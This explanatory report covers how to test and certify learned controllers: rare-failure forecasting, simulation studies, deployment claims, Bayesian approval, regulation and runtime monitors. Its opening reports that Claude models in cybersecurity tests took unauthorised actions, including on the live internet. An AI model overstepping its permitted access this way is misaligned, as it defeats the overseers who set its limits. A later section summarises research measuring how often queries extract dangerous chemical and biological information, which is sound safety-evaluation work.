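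This kind of failure can happen without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet, and that model also took unauthorised actions there.

The number of incidents doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the tasks involved hacking and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is normal for such tests. The count also depends on the search that found the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and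 found no more. That is reassuring only to the extent that the wider search can recognise such cases, and the cases it finds don't show how many it misses. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic employees for a separate investigation.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even a test with the right conditions may be too small. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large set of queries from a much smaller set in which none had occurred.

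A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the researchers estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. One query might produce it once in 10,000 attempts and another once in a billion. Both would almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is far more dangerous. Like the robustness score for a pendulum, p shows how close a passing test came to failing.

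The researchers convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then look at the riskiest queries. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, extreme-value theory suggests that for large n the relation between ψ and ln n is often close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to larger n.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails once in a million attempts and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in n take it to about 2.67 and then 1.78. We would therefore expect the riskiest query in 10,000 to fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

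Jones and colleagues first applied this method to attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method also underestimated the risk less often, 34 percent of the time compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

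For these tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other ways to give the same information. They therefore ran a smaller check, sampling 100 or more answers per query and looking for useful instructions in any wording. The forecasts' average error in this check was a factor of about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

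A low risk on every query can still add up. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

so 100,000 queries that each fail once in 100,000 attempts produce at least one failure 63 percent of the time. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. That is still useful for deciding whether a risk is nearer to one in a million or one in ten, but not for showing that a model meets a strict limit.

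The extrapolation has two main weaknesses. The researchers tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for users whose queries differ from those in the test sets. Even with the same source, a failure with its own rare trigger may not fall on the extrapolated line. If one query in 50,000 contains the trigger, 98 percent of samples of 1,000 queries won't include it.

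The method would also take more work to apply to robots. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a given sentence in a single pass through the network, but a tester would have to estimate the probability that a robot drops a cup by running many rollouts from each starting state.

### What toy environments do well

The main advantage of a toy environment is that testers can run it many times. At one minute each, the 93,800 LIBERO-MOR rollouts would take about 65 days of continuous work on a real robot arm, not counting the time to reset the scene, so repeating the study there for each new version of a model would be impractical.

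Simulation also lets testers change one thing at a time, as Fei and colleagues did when they blacked out one camera. Toy tasks are therefore still useful for finding counterexamples and mechanisms, even when the controller is a foundation model.

Liang and colleagues used this control to separate instruction-following from physical skill. They built groups of tests in the simulator RoboTwin, with only the instruction differing within each group. The robot starts every test in a group from the same state, and the first camera image is identical down to the pixel, so any systematic difference in its behaviour must come from the instruction.

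CogACT2 passed every test in which it had to either press or lift a stapler, so it clearly uses some instructions. It did much worse at stacking red, green and blue blocks in a requested order, building the right tower in 10.8 percent of runs. The same model completes RoboTwin's ordinary three-block stacking task 92.5 percent of the time, so dexterity isn't the main problem. Because there are six possible orders, a model with that skill that always built the same tower would score about 15 percent. None of the nine models in the comparison scored above 14.2 percent, so they may all be ignoring the requested order.

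## Wording and judging a deployment claim

A claim that a pendulum network passes the balancing test in at least 95 percent of rollouts can be a complete description of a simulation. Someone deciding whether to use a real machine also needs to know how the testers checked the simulator, what they left out, and what new evidence would make them withdraw the claim.

### The parts of a claim

A defensible claim has seven parts:

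- the controller, identified by its exact weights, settings and surrounding software
- the conditions, with the range of each one and the way the testers drew them
- the success criterion, including the time horizon
- the success or failure rate, with its interval and the number of independent runs
- the simulator, its settings and the real measurements that support it
- the exclusions, meaning conditions nobody tested and known differences from the real machine
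- the events that would lead the developers to withdraw the claim

The European Commission's 2022 rules for automated vehicles already formalize the first item by having the manufacturer define an identification number for the software that matters to the approval. Without a similar identifier, a developer could retrain a controller and keep citing the old version's results.

Developers should choose the withdrawal conditions before deployment. After a failure, it is tempting to find a reason why that particular run shouldn't count.

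### Rewriting a claim about a quadrotor

Suppose a company has tested a learned controller in 299 simulated 60-second quadrotor flights, and none failed. The engineers drew the wind speed, payload and sensor delay uniformly at random. They also measured the real motors' thrust and ran 20 paired trials outdoors in winds of up to 4 metres per second. The left column of the table contains the company's advertisement, and the right column what the tests support.

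| Advertisement | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Our AI pilot flies quadrotors safely. | Version 3.2 of our network, with frozen weights, kept one simulated model of quadrotor within 1 metre of its path for 60 seconds and landed it upright. |
| It handles winds of up to 10 metres per second. | We drew steady winds from 0 to 10 metres per second, payloads from 0 to 200 grams and sensor delays from 0 to 20 milliseconds. |
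| It is 100 percent reliable. | It succeeded in all 299 simulated flights. With 95 percent confidence, its failure rate over this mix of conditions is below 1 percent. |
| We validated it in a realistic simulator. | The simulated thrust matches our test-stand measurements. In 20 paired trials in winds of up to 4 metres per second, every real and simulated flight succeeded. We have not checked the simulator in stronger winds. |
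| It is ready for outdoor deliveries. | The results support supervised test flights in steady winds of up to 4 metres per second. We have not tested gusts, rain, obstacles or longer flights. We will withdraw this claim if we change the network or the drone, or if three of the first 50 supervised flights fail. |

The 1 percent limit comes from the zero-failure formula and applies to the failure rate averaged over all the simulated flights. Only about 30 of those flights had winds above 9 metres per second. With no failures in 30 flights, the formula gives a much weaker limit of 9.5 percent for the failure rate in those winds.

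The real flights support an even weaker claim. Twenty successes in light wind put the real failure rate there below 14 percent, and any claim of a lower rate depends on the simulator. A bound of 14 percent is enough to justify test flights with a safety pilot over an empty field, but not deliveries over a street.

The last condition for withdrawal lets the company notice if the simulator was wrong. Three or more failures in 50 flights would happen 1.4 percent of the time if the true failure rate were 1 percent, and 89 percent of the time if it were 10 percent. If the company waited for ten failures instead, it would usually miss even this tenfold error.

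### A Bayesian rule for approving landing controllers

The zero-failure formula gives a limit on the failure rate, but a manager may want the probability that the controller is good enough. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, calculate this probability for controllers that land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle in two dimensions. A landing is safe if the vehicle touches down near the target on both legs, with its speed and pitch within set limits. They require a true safe-landing rate, p, of at least 95 percent.

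The calculation starts with a prior, a description of what the tester believes about p before the test. Jiang and Yang use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s safe landings and f failures, the probability density of p is proportional to

pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

The approval probability q is the share of the area under this curve that lies between 0.95 and 1. The rule is to update q after each rollout, then approve the controller if q is at least 0.95, reject it if q is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue testing. Jiang and Yang allow no decision before 30 rollouts and stop testing at 100.

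The tests covered versions of one controller saved at different points in its training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and two versions of another controller trained with a different algorithm, SAC. The table shows five of the 12 results.

| Controller | Observed safe landings | Approval probability q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million training steps | 89.8% | 0.012 | Reject |
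| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.24 | Continue |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.57 | Continue |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approve |

The observed rate of the PPO controller trained for 10 million steps meets the requirement, but under the Bayesian rule the probability that the controller meets it is only slightly above 50%. The PPO controller also became worse between 7 and 8 million steps, so evidence about one version doesn't carry over to a later one, even if the later one has had more training.

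The rule is strict towards good controllers. With these settings, it approves after 58 rollouts if none has failed, or after 92 if one has. Two failures would require 123 rollouts, which exceeds the limit of 100. A controller that lands safely 97 percent of the time, and so meets the requirement, would gain approval in only about 28 percent of such tests. (Jiang and Yang list an approval after 74 rollouts for the SAC controller, which can't come from a single run of the rule. It may be an average over several runs.)

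A controller just below the requirement would still pass about 8 percent of the time, because repeated checking gives it two chances, at 58 rollouts and at 92. This is consistent with the 95 percent threshold, which applies to the probability that an approved controller is good, given the prior, and not to how often a particular bad controller passes. Jiang and Yang leave measuring the rule's actual rate of false approvals to future work. For anyone who needs to limit how often a bad controller passes, a method designed for that, such as the betting intervals of Chen and Weng, is a better choice.

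### What 298 clean runs support

With a uniform prior and no failures, the calculation is short. After n clean runs, the density of the success rate p is (n + 1)pⁿ, so the probability that p is above 0.99 is

1 − 0.99^(n+1).

For n = 298, this is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.9505. So 298 clean runs give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The zero-failure formula requires 299 runs because it has no prior. Here, the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success.

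Using the uniform prior means assuming, before any testing, that a failure rate between 50 and 51 percent is as likely as one between 0 and 1 percent. Experience with similar controllers could justify a more optimistic or pessimistic prior, which would change the resulting confidence, so the claim should state the prior.

Like any overall rate, p depends on the mix of conditions. Jiang and Yang warn that approval under one assumed distribution of wind, sensor noise and starting speed may not hold under another.

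Suppose only 15 of the 298 clean flights took place in strong wind. From those 15 alone, we can conclude only that the failure rate in strong wind is below 17 percent, at the same confidence. The 1 percent limit therefore doesn't apply to a coastal site where half the flights are in strong wind.

The value of q also does not account for doubt about the simulator. The same 298 results would give a q of 0.95 whether the simulated wind was accurate or badly wrong.

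### Simulated patients before human trials

An artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes is a closed loop in which a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing such controllers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in January 2008, according to its co-developer Cobelli (2022) in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

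Dalla Man and Cobelli (2009) write in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* that the decision allowed simulation to replace animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop control. The University of Virginia reports that the FDA then let researchers test an artificial pancreas in people based on simulation alone, and that this cut development time from several years to six months. Trials in people were still required before there could be a product.

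The simulator has 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. It simulates a day of treatment in under two seconds for one patient and in about ten minutes for all 300. The review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in real patients. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out poor treatments.

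That warning was justified. In *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014), the simulator's developers report that hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, was much more frequent in closed-loop trials with patients than in the simulator. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, so the simulator understated one of the main dangers of an insulin controller.

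In 2013, the developers changed how insulin acts in the simulator when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. A virtual patient still responded to the same meal in the same way at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

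I think the FDA's decision was still reasonable, because it allowed a next step in which researchers could discover the error. The same evidence would not have justified selling the device. Testing more virtual patients in 2008 would have narrowed the interval around the simulated rate of hypoglycaemia without making that rate more accurate.

### European and UN rules for automated vehicles

The European Union also accepts simulated evidence, but asks manufacturers to justify the tools. The European Commission's 2022 regulation provides for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator and the software around it. A separate part of the assessment rules covers the Commission's principles for judging how credible these toolchains are.

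The regulation also defines the standard the evidence has to meet. A vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Even a low simulated failure rate therefore has to be compared with the rate for human drivers. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of trips end in a crash would not show that a vehicle meets the standard, because human drivers crash far less often than that.

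Similar UN rules are close to taking effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global rules of their kind. But the legal process was still incomplete in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object to the new regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

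The draft regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers also have to submit a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each, and report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in use. A claim like the rewritten one for the quadrotor could be part of a safety case.

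GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a European Commission proposal to explain how assessors choose scenarios for confirmatory tests. Under the proposal, virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. Officials are separately considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in those discussions. The guidance for interpreting the new driving rules is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote is expected in March.

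### Releasing a controller in stages

A map can help engineers decide where to begin deployment and how far to extend it at each stage. It is best to start well inside the envelope, within the range where someone has checked the simulator, and in a place where a failure would do little harm. For the quadrotor, this means light winds over an empty field.

The European Union is widening its rules in this way. Since 2022, it has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit first for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The speed limit is 30 kilometres per hour, and the car has to pass extra tests, such as stopping for a small object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp.

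Success at one stage isn't evidence that the controller will succeed in harder conditions. A thousand flights in winds below 4 metres per second would give a precise failure rate for light wind, but they wouldn't check the simulator at 6 metres per second. Before raising the limit, the company should run paired trials between 4 and 6 metres per second, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

The company also needs to know where the simulated controller begins to fail, which its 299 clean flights don't show. If failures began at 14 metres per second in further simulations, a limit of 6 would leave room for a fairly large simulator error. If they began at 10.5, there would be less room, and the company should take smaller steps.

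### Monitors that detect trouble during use

The simplest runtime monitor compares measured conditions with the tested range. A quadrotor with a wind sensor could land when the wind exceeds the present limit. The European Commission requires automated valet parking systems to make a similar check, confirming that conditions match their operational design domain before they take over.

This works only for conditions that the machine can measure. A robot arm has no sensor for how unusual an object looks, so researchers have built monitors that use the controller's own inputs and outputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor, FIPER, for controllers that learned from demonstrations and can generate several different plans from the same observation.

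FIPER checks for two signs of trouble, one of which is unfamiliar observations. It detects them using a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's copy is accurate for familiar observations but tends to be wrong for new ones, so the difference between the two networks' outputs measures unfamiliarity.

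The other sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER asks the controller for a batch of plans, divides space into cells and calculates the share pᵢ of plans that put the robot's hand in each cell i at a given time. The entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if all 32 plans in a batch agree, 1 if half go left around an obstacle and half go right, and 5 if every plan goes to a different cell. The variance would be high in the left-or-right case too, although both routes may be good.

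The monitor adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one, so they didn't need any failed runs.

Across three simulated and two real tasks, the FIPER monitor caught 92 percent of failures on average, but it raised an alarm in 35 percent of successful runs. In failed runs, the alarm came about 30 percent of the way through the maximum run time. With a stricter threshold, FIPER caught 72 percent of failures and flagged 16 percent of successes. False alarms varied widely by task, occurring in 56 percent of successful runs for pushing a T-shaped block and 7 percent for pushing a chair. Each real task had only 20 test runs.

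The rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Most test runs had deliberately unfamiliar conditions, such as resized blocks, so false alarms might be rarer in a familiar workplace. But Römer and colleagues chose the period length and threshold type that worked best on the same tasks, which makes the results look somewhat better. They prove a limit on false alarms for some threshold types, including the stricter one but not the one that caught 92 percent of failures. The limit holds only for conditions like those in the successful runs used to set the thresholds.

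Unfamiliar conditions alone don't reliably predict failure. Another monitor in the comparison measures only how far an observation is from familiar ones. It caught 99 percent of failures but also flagged 76 percent of successes, because the controllers could often handle unfamiliar situations. FIPER, by contrast, would miss failures in which the controller consistently plans the wrong movement. For example, a robot that reaches for a missing bottle with the same movement every time might produce plans with almost no entropy.

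*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and, separately, for a lack of progress on the task. The progress check could catch the robot with the missing bottle. In Römer and colleagues' comparison, a consistency check of this kind, used alone, caught 52 percent of failures and flagged 17 percent of successes.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a controller fails in 10 of 1,000 runs and FIPER performs at its average rates. FIPER would catch about nine of the failures and raise about 347 false alarms, so only one alarm in 39 would signal a real failure. People who have to check every alarm may soon start ignoring them.

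Responding automatically is also risky because the fallback can fail. If every alarm triggers an emergency landing and 10 percent of those landings go wrong, about 36 runs per 1,000 would fail instead of 10. At these rates, the monitor reduces failures only if fewer than about 2.6 percent of emergency landings fail. Before relying on the monitor, the company therefore also has to map the emergency landing, starting from the states in which the alarms occur.
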